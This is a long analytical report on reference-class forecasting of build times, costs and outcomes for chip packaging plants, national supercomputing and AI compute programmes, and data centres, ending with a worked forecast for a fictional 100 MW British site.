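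Packaging expansions in Taiwan can help set the lower end of the range of build times. TSMC opened a large packaging plant in Zhunan in June 2023, about three years after construction began. It has moved faster where a building already existed. In August 2024 it bought a disused display factory in Tainan, and it began moving in packaging equipment the next year. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is also turning former sugarcane fields in Taibao, Chiayi County, into one of the world's largest packaging bases. These sites are all close to TSMC's existing staff and suppliers, so a country new to advanced packaging could hope for about 24 months at best, and only if it has a suitable building.

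Fabs can help set the upper end of the forecast range for a packaging plant. The Taylor fab's 70 months, from announcement to chips for its main customer, covers the case where the plant is finished but customers come late. A packaging plant costs less than a fab and its process has fewer steps, so one with a signed customer should usually take less than 70 months.

Together, the borrowed records widen the range to 24 to 70 months, or January 2029 to November 2032, about twice as wide as the range from the three packaging plants alone. If the plant is finished, the chance that it opens within this range might be four in five. That figure is a judgement, because a percentile can't be calculated from such a mixture of records. About one in six of the fabs with a known outcome were cancelled. If this plant has the same chance of cancellation, the chance that it opens within the range falls to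 about two in three.

Details about the site and the operator would justify narrowing the range. If the site has an empty building with power and the operator already runs the same process elsewhere, that would point to the Taiwanese end. If the site is undeveloped and the operator is new to packaging, the fab record is the better guide, and the government's January 2030 date would be close to a best case.

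## State technology and computing programmes

National technology programmes are harder to judge than a packaging plant, which has opened once it ships working packages. Most programmes combine several projects with research and subsidies, and they run long enough for a government to change the goal or a later one to drop it. A programme can also finish on time but produce something that nobody wants by then.

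### Four outcomes to score

A forecaster can deal with this by scoring four outcomes separately, each against the first target that the government published:

- Date: when the programme delivered, compared with when its sponsors said it would.
- Cost: what it cost, compared with the first budget.
- Capacity delivered: how much of the promised computing or equipment exists and works.
- Use or strategic goal: whether people use the result, and whether the country got what it wanted, such as a domestic industry or independence from foreign suppliers.

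Date, cost and capacity are usually enough to judge a building project. A state technology programme also needs to be judged on whether it created the intended industry, because a government can buy every machine it promised without achieving that. The comparison should use the original targets, since governments often revise them midway and then report success against the new ones.

### Six programmes

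The six programmes in the table are a deliberately varied set, so the share that succeeded is not a reliable estimate of how often such programmes succeed. Two came from the same Japanese ministry, one with a reputation for success and the other for failure. France's Plan Calcul was an early European attempt to create a domestic supply of computers. The other three are national supercomputers, the closest public precedents for a national AI cluster. Ministers cancelled one of them.

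| Programme | Date | Cost | Capacity delivered | Use or strategic goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project, Japan, 1976–1980 | On time | About as planned | Met | Met |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | On time | Below early proposals | Low end of the hardware target | Missed |
| Plan Calcul, France, 1966–1975 | Ended early | No fixed total | Computers built and sold | Missed |
| Aurora, United States | 6–7 years late | $200 million became $500 million | More than five times the first target | Partly met |
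| JUPITER, Germany | About a year late | No reported overrun | Met | Mostly met |
| UK exascale machine, Edinburgh | Missed its 2025 start | £800 million, later £750 million | None by the first date | Missed so far |

Japan's industry ministry, MITI, set up the VLSI project with five rival computer makers. VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, means fitting a very large number of transistors on one chip. The companies feared IBM's next generation of computers and wanted the tools and methods to make denser memory chips. The project cost about ¥70 billion, of which the ministry paid roughly 40%. Within a few years, Japanese companies had most of the world market for the next generation of memory chips. It is uncertain how much credit the project deserves, because the companies were also investing heavily on their own. But its goal was narrow, and the companies that did the research intended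 to sell the results.

MITI was more ambitious with its next big computing programme, the Fifth Generation project. The ministry wanted computers that would reason using formal logic, and early plans included machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The project ended on schedule in 1992. Its engineers had built parallel computers that could perform over 100 million logical inferences a second, at the bottom of the original target range of 100 million to one billion. Hardly anyone outside the project used them. Ordinary workstations had improved so much that the specialised machines had little advantage, and the most ambitious applications never appeared. A forecaster who scored the project only on its schedule, cost and hardware would have called it a success.

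Charles de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul after the American government held up the export of a supercomputer that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme, and General Electric took control of Bull, the main French computer maker. The plan created a national computer company, CII, which built and sold computers. In 1975 a new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, abandoned the plan, and CII merged with the French arm of the American company Honeywell. The plan's research institute survives as Inria, so the money wasn't all wasted, but France did not get an independent computer industry. The plan had no single completion date or total budget, so it is impossible to calculate an overrun.

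### National supercomputers

The Aurora supercomputer shows how much the choice of target can matter. The US Department of Energy ordered it from Intel in 2015 for Argonne National Laboratory. It was due in 2018, with a peak speed of 180 petaflops, or 180 million billion calculations a second. Intel then cancelled the processor planned for Aurora. The department changed the order to an exascale machine, capable of at least a billion billion calculations a second, and moved the date to 2021. Trouble with Intel's new chips delayed that version too. Aurora passed one exaflop in May 2024 and opened to researchers in January 2025.

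Aurora's original plan allowed 44 months from the contract to the end of 2018, but the project took 117, an overrun of 166%. It was three to four years late against the 2021 target. The finished machine has a peak speed of about two exaflops, eleven times the first target, for two and a half times the price. Cost per unit of capacity therefore fell by more than three-quarters, though computing was getting cheaper everywhere in those years. Under the plan in place after 2019, Aurora was meant to be the first American exascale computer, but another machine, Frontier, reached exascale first, in 2022.

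The JUPITER project, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, went much more smoothly. Its hosts expected to start installing the machine in 2023. It opened in September 2025 and reached one exaflop that November. The builders used Nvidia chips that were already on sale and prefabricated modules instead of a conventional building. A year later JUPITER was still among the world's ten most powerful systems, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), published by the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the public body that buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries. The project did less for European chip supply, because the European processor planned for a smaller part of the machine was years late and had not arrived when the machine opened.

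The British government chose Edinburgh for its exascale machine in October 2023, with installation due to start in 2025. In August 2024 a new government cancelled the £800 million project, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. Ministers revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A forecaster would have scored the project as cancelled in September 2024 but would score it as delayed today. Either way, forecasters could see before the election that it had an announced site and date but no secure funding.

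Both Plan Calcul and the Edinburgh machine were stopped after a change of leadership. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are a reason to check whether an election falls between a programme's announcement and its main spending.

### How famous failures distort the record

People tend to remember programmes that failed spectacularly. Suppose 30 out of 100 programmes fail, and people still discuss 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. They will discuss 24 failures and 14 successes, so programmes will seem to fail 63% of the time rather than 30%.

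The Department of Energy bought three exascale machines, and Aurora had by far the longest delay. Frontier was due in 2021 and reached exascale in May 2022, though most researchers had to wait until 2023 to use it. El Capitan was due for delivery in late 2022 and appeared in the world rankings in November 2024. A forecaster who used all three machines would expect a delay of one to two years, with some chance of a much longer one, while a forecaster who knew only about Aurora would expect a far longer delay.

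Officials are biased towards successful precedents. A ministry that wants money for a chip programme will cite Japan's VLSI project and leave out the Fifth Generation project. The best protection is to choose the reference class by a rule that doesn't depend on outcomes, such as including every exascale machine that a government ordered before 2022, and then look up the results.

### Obsolescence

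The Fifth Generation's computers worked, but competitors had caught up by the time they were ready. AI clusters face the same risk because chips improve so quickly. Suppose that the computing power one can buy for a given price doubles every *T* years. If a government buys chips and then waits *t* years for power, their value relative to new chips is:

relative value = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, chips that sit unused for three years have about 35% of the performance of new ones bought for the same money. A delayed cluster may therefore be too weak for the models its users want to train, whereas a bridge that opens late can still carry as much traffic as planned.

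*The AI Gigafactory* reports a warning that much of the budget for Europe's planned AI gigafactories could go on chips that lose value before the sites open. The risk depends heavily on when operators order the chips. If construction runs late and the chips aren't yet on order, the operator can buy better ones, as eventually happened with Aurora. The risk is greatest when the chips arrive on time but the building or power supply is late. The European call for bids reduces the risk somewhat by letting operators buy hardware in either of two phases.

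Forecasters should record capacity both as the number of chips and as a share of what leading companies have at the time, because a country can meet a target of 100,000 chips and still fall further behind those companies.

### IT projects and their extreme overruns

Six programmes are too few to estimate percentiles, but there is much more data on information technology projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, which cost $56.5 billion in total. About half came from companies and half from American federal agencies, which released their records under freedom of information law. For 4,677 of the projects, the data include both the cost estimate in the final business case and the final cost.

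The median project cost almost exactly its estimate, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average, because some overran enormously. The worst overrun was on a small piece of workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

The researchers found that the largest overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. Let *x* be the final cost divided by the estimate. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the density is proportional to *x*^(−2.3), which means that the share costing at least *x* times the estimate is:

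share = (*x*/2)^(−1.3)

About 41% of these projects therefore cost at least four times the estimate, and 5% cost at least twenty times. If overruns followed a bell curve, a project that had already doubled its budget would be very unlikely to double it again. There were 495 such projects, or 10.6% of the 4,677. (The paper gives 26.5%, which presumably refers to a smaller group, such as the projects that went over budget.)

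The statistical tests support the power law reasonably well. The data differed significantly from a lognormal distribution, the usual alternative, but not from the power law. The pattern also held for small and large projects and for public and private ones.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the average cost overrun of IT projects "does not exist", because in one part of the tail extreme values are so common that the theoretical mean would be infinite. That conclusion seems too strong. Whether a mean exists depends on the very end of the tail. Their main fit gives a finite mean, and the mean was infinite only when they fitted the curve from a starting point between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. Real overruns are also limited, since the sponsor will eventually stop paying. Even so, an average from a small sample will usually be too low because the sample is unlikely to include the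 worst cases.

The data are probably too favourable as well. Only 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached agreed to share records, and those are probably better managed than the rest. The dataset also excludes abandoned projects.

Schedule overruns look less extreme than cost overruns. The researchers had schedules for 962 projects, and the distribution of delays had a thinner tail, with an exponent of 3.3 compared with 2.3 for costs. On that fit, about a quarter of the projects that ran more than 8% late took at least twice as long as planned.

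Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book *How Big Things Get Done* gives a better-known version of the cost figures, in which 18% of IT projects overran by at least 50%, and the average overrun among those projects was 447%. The mean for all IT projects was 73%, so the other 82% must have finished about 9% under budget on average. These figures also imply that the P80 uplift is at most 50%, well below the mean, so even P80 budgets could leave a large portfolio of IT projects short of money.

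### Why one fault can spread

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. Changing a payments database, for example, may require changes to every program that reads it, and those can lead to further changes. They compare this to a forest fire, in which the damage depends on how many trees stand close together.

A computer simulation tested the idea. Each simulated project had 300 components. About half had no connections, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25, and one had 75. The program picked one component at random, gave it a random overrun, and applied the same overrun to every component connected to it. After 5,000 runs, the largest total overruns followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data.

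The simulation shows that the explanation is possible, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is right. The researchers chose the highly connected components in advance and allowed the initial overrun to be as large as the biggest one in their data. The simulated power law also begins at about 29 times the budget, while the real one begins at twice. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested the mechanism on real projects. Some overruns may have simpler causes, such as a client who keeps asking for more.

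### Software projects and AI servers

For a ministry, buying AI servers is very different from writing new tax software. The servers are standard products with a quoted price, and the supplier has already sold thousands of them. Engineers can replace a failed server without redesigning the others. In Flyvbjerg's terms, this is closer to building a solar farm than a dam, so applying the 73% average overrun for IT to the whole purchase would be a mistake.

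Some parts of an AI cluster behave like software projects. Thousands of chips have to work together on a single training run, so a fault in the network or its software can affect all of them. A new type of chip adds more risk, as it did for the Aurora supercomputer. Public programmes also tend to need their own software for allocating computing time, charging users and protecting government data.

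It makes sense to forecast a programme's own software separately from the rest of the budget. Suppose a €1 billion programme spends €900 million on buildings and standard equipment and €100 million on its own software. A 73% uplift would add €730 million if applied to the whole budget, but €73 million if applied only to the software. The split works less well for forecasting completion dates, because a delay in the software that gives users access can leave the equipment idle.

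### Renting chips in India

The fastest way for a government to obtain AI computing is to pay for chips that companies already have or can readily buy. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years and a target of at least 10,000 AI chips. Officials relied on private cloud companies rather than building a national data centre. They asked the companies to offer chips at competitive hourly prices, and subsidised up to 40% of the cost for eligible users such as start-ups and researchers.

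Users could apply for computing time through a government portal from March 2025, a year after the programme's approval. Later that year, suppliers' commitments reached about 38,000 chips, nearly four times the target. The programme therefore scores very well on timing and, at first sight, on capacity.

The capacity figure counts chips that suppliers have agreed to provide, which are not always in place. When the responsible minister announced the first 18,693 in January 2025, he said that only about 10,000 were ready. The total also mixes chips of very different power. If a supplier would have installed the chips anyway, the programme has changed who uses them without adding to the country's computing capacity. To assess use, a forecaster would need to know how many chip-hours people booked and what they did with them.

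Renting also leaves the country dependent on foreign chip designers. India hopes to change that, and in early 2025 the same minister spoke of an Indian AI chip within three to five years. That forecast belongs in a different reference class, with fab projects such as Dholera and Rapidus. Renting 38,000 chips in the first two years shows that the government can run a tender, but it is almost no evidence of whether India can design or manufacture a competitive processor.

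### The European gigafactories

The EU's AI gigafactory plan is difficult to follow because the number of sites and the budget keep changing. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* describes a 2025 plan for four or five sites costing €20 billion. By June 2026 the plan seemed to be shrinking. The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that only two of the five sites could get funding before 2028, and that the number of interested companies had fallen from 70 to about 10. Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga of Bloomberg also pointed to unclear demand and uncertainty about when subsidies would be available. Yet on July 30 the EU invited bids for up to seven sites, with a headline figure of €30 billion.

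Official documents make it possible to reconcile these numbers. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, gives the maximum EU contribution per site:

| Type of site | Number | EU money, phase one | EU money, phase two | Total for all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (Lot 1) | Up to 4 | €100 million each | €400 million each | €2 billion |
| Larger (Lot 2) | Up to 3 | €200 million each | €800 million each | €3 billion |

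The EU's contribution comes to €5 billion. Member states are expected to match it, bringing public money to €10 billion, and the EU hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. As in the 2025 plan, about 17% would come from the EU, 17% from member states and 66% from industry. However, the €20 billion in the 2025 plan was the total, including public money, and the €20 billion in the new plan is only the private part.

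The June reports and the July announcement are also compatible. Phase one adds up to €1 billion of EU money for all seven sites. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only this money, and the other €4 billion depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed. Under the 2025 plan, the EU's 17% share of a €4 billion site would have been €680 million, so €1 billion would have covered its share of one site and part of another. The EU appears to have spread limited early money over the first phases of more sites. The plan grew by half, but the committed EU money is about 3% of the headline figure, or 7% if member states match it.

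Planned capacity grew more slowly than the budget. The smaller sites must eventually have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and the larger ones at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Seven sites would have at least 600,000, compared with about 500,000 for five sites under the earlier plan. The requirements are set as multiples of the capacity of Europe's most powerful existing AI facility, which implies that it has about 25,000 chips. In phase one, a smaller site only needs to match that number, and a larger one is expected to reach up to twice as many. All seven might therefore have about 250,000 chips, or 42% of the final minimum, when they officially open.

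The Next Web also describes each site as having one gigawatt of power. That looks too high for 100,000 chips, which would need about 220 MW at the ratio of chips to power planned for Loughton.

The EU's AI gigafactory programme is already behind schedule, and no contracts exist yet. The EU planned to open bidding in May 2026 but opened it at the end of July. Bids were due on November 12, and officials later extended the deadline to December 3. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed that extension to a lack of bids, but bidders often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids in October meant little. On November 5, officials extended the deadline for the smaller sites again, to February 4, 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more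 time to complete their budget procedures and commit money, which is better evidence of a funding problem than the lack of bids.

None of this will count as a delay under the official timetable, which gives operators 18 months from signing the contract to start operations. If officials sign in spring 2027, the first sites would be due in autumn 2028, but a later signature would move the deadline. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives forecasters a fixed baseline. It promised selection in early 2027 and operations within 18 months, which implies that sites would open around the third quarter of 2028. Slides from EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), held six weeks earlier, would be a poor baseline because they describe every detail as "preliminary and non-binding".

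Eighteen months is feasible for a bidder that already has a building and power. Others will struggle, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the time to power for a 100 MW site in Germany at 42 months. The bids are likely to vary a lot in how ready their sites are. In November, Nokia, Telia, Nscale and two other companies announced a joint bid to spread one gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that the Swedish part had no location yet.

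Public money is at less risk here than in most such programmes. The EU and member states promise to buy computing time once it is available, rather than pay to build the sites, so they should owe little for a site that never opens. But private investors must finance construction first, and they may decline if they doubt there will be enough demand beyond the public purchases.

That demand could also determine whether the programme meets its strategic goal. The rules allow large foreign cloud companies to be anchor customers, and the services those companies sell from the sites may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that these are the companies the EU wants to depend on less. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that most of the chips will probably be American too. Europe could therefore remain about as dependent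 as before, even if all seven gigafactories open on time and are fully used.

### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates started with a clearer plan and much more money. During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, he and the UAE's president unveiled a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1 GW data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 is building this first data centre, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. Its first 200 MW was due to come online in 2026.

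In early December 2026, G42's data centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, calls the first phase complete, but Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was only just entering commissioning. Unless commissioning takes less than a month, the chips will start running in 2027. Missing the date by a few months would still be a good result for a project of this size, particularly during a war.

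The 200 MW first phase is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the campus, so the later phases matter far more. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says officials plan to spread the later phases over several locations, possibly with some facilities underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Both accounts may be true, because the sources expected the first phase to go ahead with only minor changes.

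If the government adopts a new layout, it may also set new dates. Forecasters should still score the 5 GW target against the original dates, but they should count capacity at every replacement site, because a dispersed network that delivers 5 GW would meet the target even if the single campus is never built.

The reported cost of $30 billion for the first gigawatt is plausible, since Epoch AI's figure for typical costs implies about $34 billion for a site with a total power demand of 1 GW. Air defences and blast-resistant concrete would add to that.

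Stargate UAE's strategic goal is the hardest of the four outcomes to score. The UAE wants to become a global AI power, and a gigawatt of working data centres would give it far more computing power than most countries have. But to get the chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. It will own much of the infrastructure but still depend on the US government for new chips.

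## Turning the records into one dated forecast

Suppose the British government approves a 100 MW AI data centre in January 2027 and promises that it will run its first chips within 24 months, by January 2029. The plan is fictional, but there are real records to judge it by. A forecast needs five inputs, and only one of them comes from a published record:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Promised time | 24 months | Part of the fictional plan |
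| Median time for the class | 34 months | Published estimate, part data and part judgement |
| Spread around the median | 0.4 | Assumption, checked below against American data |
| Chance of ever opening | 80% | Assumption, checked below against American data |
| Weight on the project's own details | 0.3 | Assumption |

The 34-month figure is Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the time to power in Britain, counted from project approval. We assume that the fictional plan already has its permits and a power agreement, as their definition of approval requires. Many announced plans would not meet that definition. Nscale's Loughton site, which is close in size at up to 90 MW, had a date and a customer but no confirmed power, so the 34-month figure would not have applied to it.

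### The chance of meeting the date

A median alone gives no probabilities for other dates, so the forecaster also needs a spread. A lognormal distribution suits durations because they can't fall below zero but can run very long. In this distribution, the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. With a spread of 0.4 in that logarithm, about two-thirds of projects finish within a factor of 1.5 of the median, here between 23 and 51 months.

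The chance of opening within *t* months is:

chance = Φ(ln(*t* / median) / spread)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. For the promised date, ln(24/34) is −0.348. Dividing by 0.4 gives −0.87, and 19% of the curve lies below that. Promising 24 months therefore means claiming that the project will be faster than four in five of its class.

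For the P80, the calculation runs in the other direction:

P80 = median × e^(0.84 × spread) = 34 × e^0.337 ≈ 48 months

The P50 date is then November 2029 and the P80 date is January 2031, two years after the promise.

The spread of 0.4 is the least well supported of these numbers, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't publish one. The best check is *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), in which US Federal Reserve economists used construction records for American data centres from 2003 to 2025. For 48 projects worth over $250 million, the median time from construction start to completion was 18 months. A tenth took 10 months or less, and a tenth took 35 or more. Those figures imply a spread of 0.46 on the fast side and 0.52 on the slow side.

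Some of that variation comes from differences in size among the 48 projects, so a class of only 100 MW sites should vary less. But the American figures leave out the time between planning and construction, which varied far more, from 2 months or less for the fastest tenth of large projects to 37 months or more for the slowest tenth. An approved project has already been through most of that period, but perhaps not all of it. A spread of 0.4 is defensible but probably a little low.

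### Projects that never open

These probabilities apply only if the site opens at all. If it has an 80% chance of ever opening, the chance of meeting the promised date is 0.80 × 19%, or about 15%. The same multiplication applies to every later date:

| Date | Months from approval | Chance if the site ever opens | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 24 | 19% | 15% |
| November 2029 | 34 | 50% | 40% |
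| January 2031 | 48 | 80% | 64% |
| October 2031 | 57 | 90% | 72% |
| January 2033 | 72 | 97% | 78% |

The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about month 39, in spring 2030. The last column approaches 80% but never reaches it, so nobody can promise any date for this project with 80% confidence, however distant. A ministry that publishes a P80 should therefore make clear whether it has allowed for cancellation.

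The 80% is an assumption, but data from Brandsaas and colleagues suggest a plausible range. Developers abandoned 33% of the American projects in their sample during planning, and 30% of those over $250 million. The annual rate ranged from about 20% to 45%. They abandoned very few projects after construction began. The fictional plan is between these stages, with permits and power but no construction yet, so its chance of opening should be between 70% and nearly 100%.

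British conditions are a reason not to go much above 80%. *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the research group Science Works found no announced tenant for more than two-fifths of Britain's proposed data centre capacity. A project without a tenant may not be worth building, even if it has everything construction requires.

The chance of meeting the promised date depends little on the exact chance of ever opening. If the chance of ever opening were 67%, the chance of meeting the date would be 13%. At 95%, it would be 18%.

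### Projects that have not finished yet

Science Works also found that only 13% of planned British capacity was under construction. A purely British reference class would therefore contain few finished projects and many unfinished ones. Leaving out the unfinished ones, which include most of the slowest, would make British projects look faster than they are, as it does for fabs.

Statisticians call the unfinished projects censored. If a project has been under way for 40 months and hasn't opened, nobody knows its final duration, but it must be more than 40 months.

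Suppose a forecaster has records of ten approved projects, again fictional. Five opened after 20, 24, 28, 30 and 36 months. The other five are still unfinished after 26, 32, 38, 40 and 44 months. The median of the finished projects is 28 months. The standard way to include the others is the Kaplan–Meier method, which recalculates the unfinished share each time a project opens, counting only projects that have been followed for that long:

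| Month | Still unfinished and followed this far | Opened this month | Share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 24 | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 28 | 7 | 1 | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 69% × 5/6 = 57% |
| 36 | 4 | 1 | 57% × 3/4 = 43% |

The number of projects being followed drops from nine to seven between months 24 and 28 because one project opened and another is only 26 months old. The unfinished share falls below half at month 36, so the estimated median is 36 months, eight months longer than the median for the finished projects alone. Treating the unfinished projects as if they all opened today would also be wrong, and would give a median of 31 months.

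The American data have the same problem. In the Federal Reserve sample, 113 large projects had a recorded construction start but only 48 had a recorded completion. Most of the other 65 were presumably still under construction, so the 18-month median for large projects is probably too short. The gap is proportionally smaller across projects of all sizes, with 715 completions for 981 starts.

Censoring probably distorts the abandonment rate too. Brandsaas and colleagues excluded recent plans from their estimates until they had started construction or been abandoned. They counted a project with no reported outcome as abandoned only after 48 months in planning, whereas half of the projects that started did so within six months. Among recent plans, starts therefore enter the data sooner than unreported abandonments, and the true abandonment rate may be above 33%. The 48-month rule also causes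 a smaller error in the opposite direction, because about 5% of the projects that start take longer than 48 months and are wrongly counted as abandoned.

Cancelled projects need separate treatment. If a forecaster enters a cancelled project as unfinished, the Kaplan–Meier calculation treats it as one that would have opened eventually, like the rest, so the result assumes no cancellations. That is acceptable if the forecaster then multiplies the result by the chance of ever opening, as in the table of dates above.

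The method also assumes that unfinished projects are otherwise similar to finished ones. In Britain, the unfinished projects may be slower because they joined a longer grid queue. In June 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, counted 315 data centres waiting for connections, according to InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026). They had asked for 73 GW, more than the country's total capacity, which the article gives as 45 GW.

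### When several parts must be ready

A forecaster can estimate the building, power and chips separately instead of using a record of whole sites. The site opens when the last of them is ready. If each has a 70% chance of being ready by the promised date and their delays are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If all three are always either on time or late together, the chance is 70%.

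The real chance that all three parts are on time lies in between, because some causes delay several parts at once. Suppose there is a one in five chance of a financing problem that would make all three late, and that otherwise each part has an 87.5% chance of being on time. Each part still has a 70% chance overall (0.8 × 87.5%), but the chance that all three are on time rises to 54%.

The shared causes most likely to affect a data centre are:

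- Money. If a lender withdraws, the developer may have to stop construction and postpone its orders for transformers and chips.
- The main customer. The customer often decides which chips the site will use and when, and its contract may be the security for the loans.
- A change of chip. New chips may need different cooling and more power per rack, so the developer has to change the building and the electrical design as well.
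- Government. A moratorium or a new review can hold up permits and grid connections together.

At Loughton, the power delay and Microsoft's withdrawal came within weeks of each other, which suggests that Microsoft left because the power was late. That explanation is not confirmed, because Reuters gave no reason for the withdrawal and Microsoft declined to comment, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center*.

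Correlation between a project's parts improves its chance of meeting the date, because problems are then concentrated in a few projects instead of being spread over many. But when such a project is late, several things have usually gone wrong, and it may be harder to rescue.

If three independent parts are equally likely to be on time and have a 19% chance of all being on time, each has a 58% chance. The builder, the utility and the chip supplier could each truthfully tell the minister that they will probably be ready by January 2029, and the site would still have less than a one in five chance of being ready by then. For the whole site to have an 80% chance, the ministry would need a P93 date from each of them.

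### Counting the same delay twice

The 34-month figure for whole sites already includes the wait for a grid connection, so a forecaster who adds another year for "grid risk" and predicts 46 months has counted the same delay twice. An uplift corrects for optimism in a planner's promise, so a forecaster can apply one to the promised 24 months or start from the class's 34 months, but shouldn't apply one to the 34 months. That figure is an estimate of how long projects really take, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues were already skeptical of announced dates when they made it.

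A forecaster who knows how the site will get its power should replace the median rather than add to it. The chance of opening within 24 months is 16% with a median of 36 months, roughly the wait for a Scottish grid connection, and 1% with a median of 60 months, which a connection can take elsewhere in Britain. Both figures are too low if part of the grid wait came before approval, but they show that a site's location and power source can matter more than anything else in the forecast. InternetUA reports plans to build dedicated gas power stations for about 100 British data centres.

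Adding separate uplifts for parallel work causes a similar error. Suppose past projects suggest P80 delays of 6 months for the building, 12 for power and 4 for chips. These add up to 22 months, but if all three delays occurred at once, the building and chips would be ready before the power, and the site would open 12 months late. Delays add up only when one task can't start until another ends. Even then, the sum of several P80 delays usually exceeds the P80 of the total, because the tasks seldom all go badly together.

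Delays recorded for individual parts of a project may not be independent. A developer who learns that power will be a year late has good reason to slow construction and postpone the chips. All three parts then appear in the records as a year late, although only power caused the delay. A forecaster who treats these as three independent risks will be much too pessimistic.

Some additions to the forecast are legitimate because the reference class leaves out certain periods. If the government had promised the full 100 MW within 24 months, rather than just the first chips, the extra year to reach full capacity would raise the median to 46 months and lower the chance of meeting the deadline to about 5%. Forecasts that count from the announcement need a similar addition.

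### Adjusting for the project itself

So far the forecast has ignored everything particular about the project except its size, country and stage. Suppose an engineer with no stake in the outcome now reviews the plans and thinks that 24 months is realistic. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule for combining such a judgement with the record:

forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

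Here *r* is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and actual results. If it is 0, the estimates have been worthless and the forecaster should use the class average. If it is 1, they have been perfect and the forecaster should ignore the class. With an *r* of 0.3, and the class median standing in for the average:

34 + 0.3 × (24 − 34) = 31 months

The forecast moves earlier, from November 2029 to August 2029. The chance of meeting the promised date rises from 19% to 26%, or to 21% after allowing for cancellation. The P80 falls from 48 to 43 months.

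Few people have an intuition for correlations, so Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking how often the expert would have correctly predicted which of two past projects would do better. If that share is *p*, then 2*p* − 1 is a rough substitute for *r*. An *r* of 0.3 corresponds to being right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That seems a reasonable guess for an engineer who compares data centre plans, but a firm with records of its past estimates could measure it.

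The rule is called shrinkage because it shrinks the gap between the estimate and the average. It corrects for experts' tendency to treat their impressions as perfect predictors of results. An expert who finds a plan more impressive than nine out of ten others tends to predict a result better than nine out of ten others. As Flyvbjerg describes it, the method also widens the planner's range towards the range for the class. If the engineer says "22 to 27 months", the forecaster should keep a range close to the class's. An estimate with an *r* of 0.3 justifies narrowing the class's spread by less than 5%.

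The engineer's estimate is much more useful in the formula than the government's promise, because it could have come out at 40 months. If planners promise about 24 months for most British data centres and the projects take 34, a promise of 24 doesn't distinguish this project from the others, and *r* for such promises is close to zero. For the same reason, Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller uplift only when planners have evidence that they estimate significantly better than the planners of the past projects did, and would require a larger one if they estimate worse. When Arup reviewed Edinburgh's Tram Line 2, it found the case for a reduction weak because the promoter had not used advanced risk analysis.

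Three kinds of evidence justify an earlier date:

- A repeat builder. If the same company has opened several similar sites with much the same team, its own record can serve as a second, narrower class. One fast site isn't enough.
- Delivered equipment. Transformers in a warehouse can't be late. But they bring the opening forward only if they would otherwise have been among the last things to arrive.
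- A signed connection with an early date. The utility should have committed itself to a month and need no new lines. A signature alone proves little here, because every project in the 34-month class has already confirmed its power. Rewarding the plan for it would be another form of double counting.

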